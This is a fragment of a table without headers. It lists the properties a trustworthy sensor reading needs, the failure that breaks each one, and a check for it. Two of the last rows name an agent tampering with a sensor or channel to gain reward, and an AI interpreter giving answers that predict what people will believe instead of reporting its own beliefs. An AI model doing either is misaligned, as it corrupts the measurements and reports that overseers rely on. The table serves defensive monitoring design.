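| The reading changes when the measured quantity changes | a stuck gateway or a replayed recording | change the heater's power at random, in secret |
| Little else changes the reading | sun on the thermometer | compare it with a thermometer in the shade |
| The size of its errors is known | a thermometer that always reads 10 degrees too high | test it at a known temperature |
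| The reading comes from the right device, unaltered and up to date | a substitute device or a forged message | require signatures that include a new random number |
| No single fault can affect both the sensor and the check on it | a shared gateway that falsifies everything | trace the cables, power supplies and manufacturers |
| The state stays observable without any 2q of the sensors | up to q falsified sensors | work it out from a model of the system |
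| The agent can't gain by changing the reading | tampering for reward | look for ways in which its actions could affect the sensor or the channel |
| An AI that interprets the readings reports its own beliefs | answers that only predict what people will believe | examine its internal states as well as its answers |
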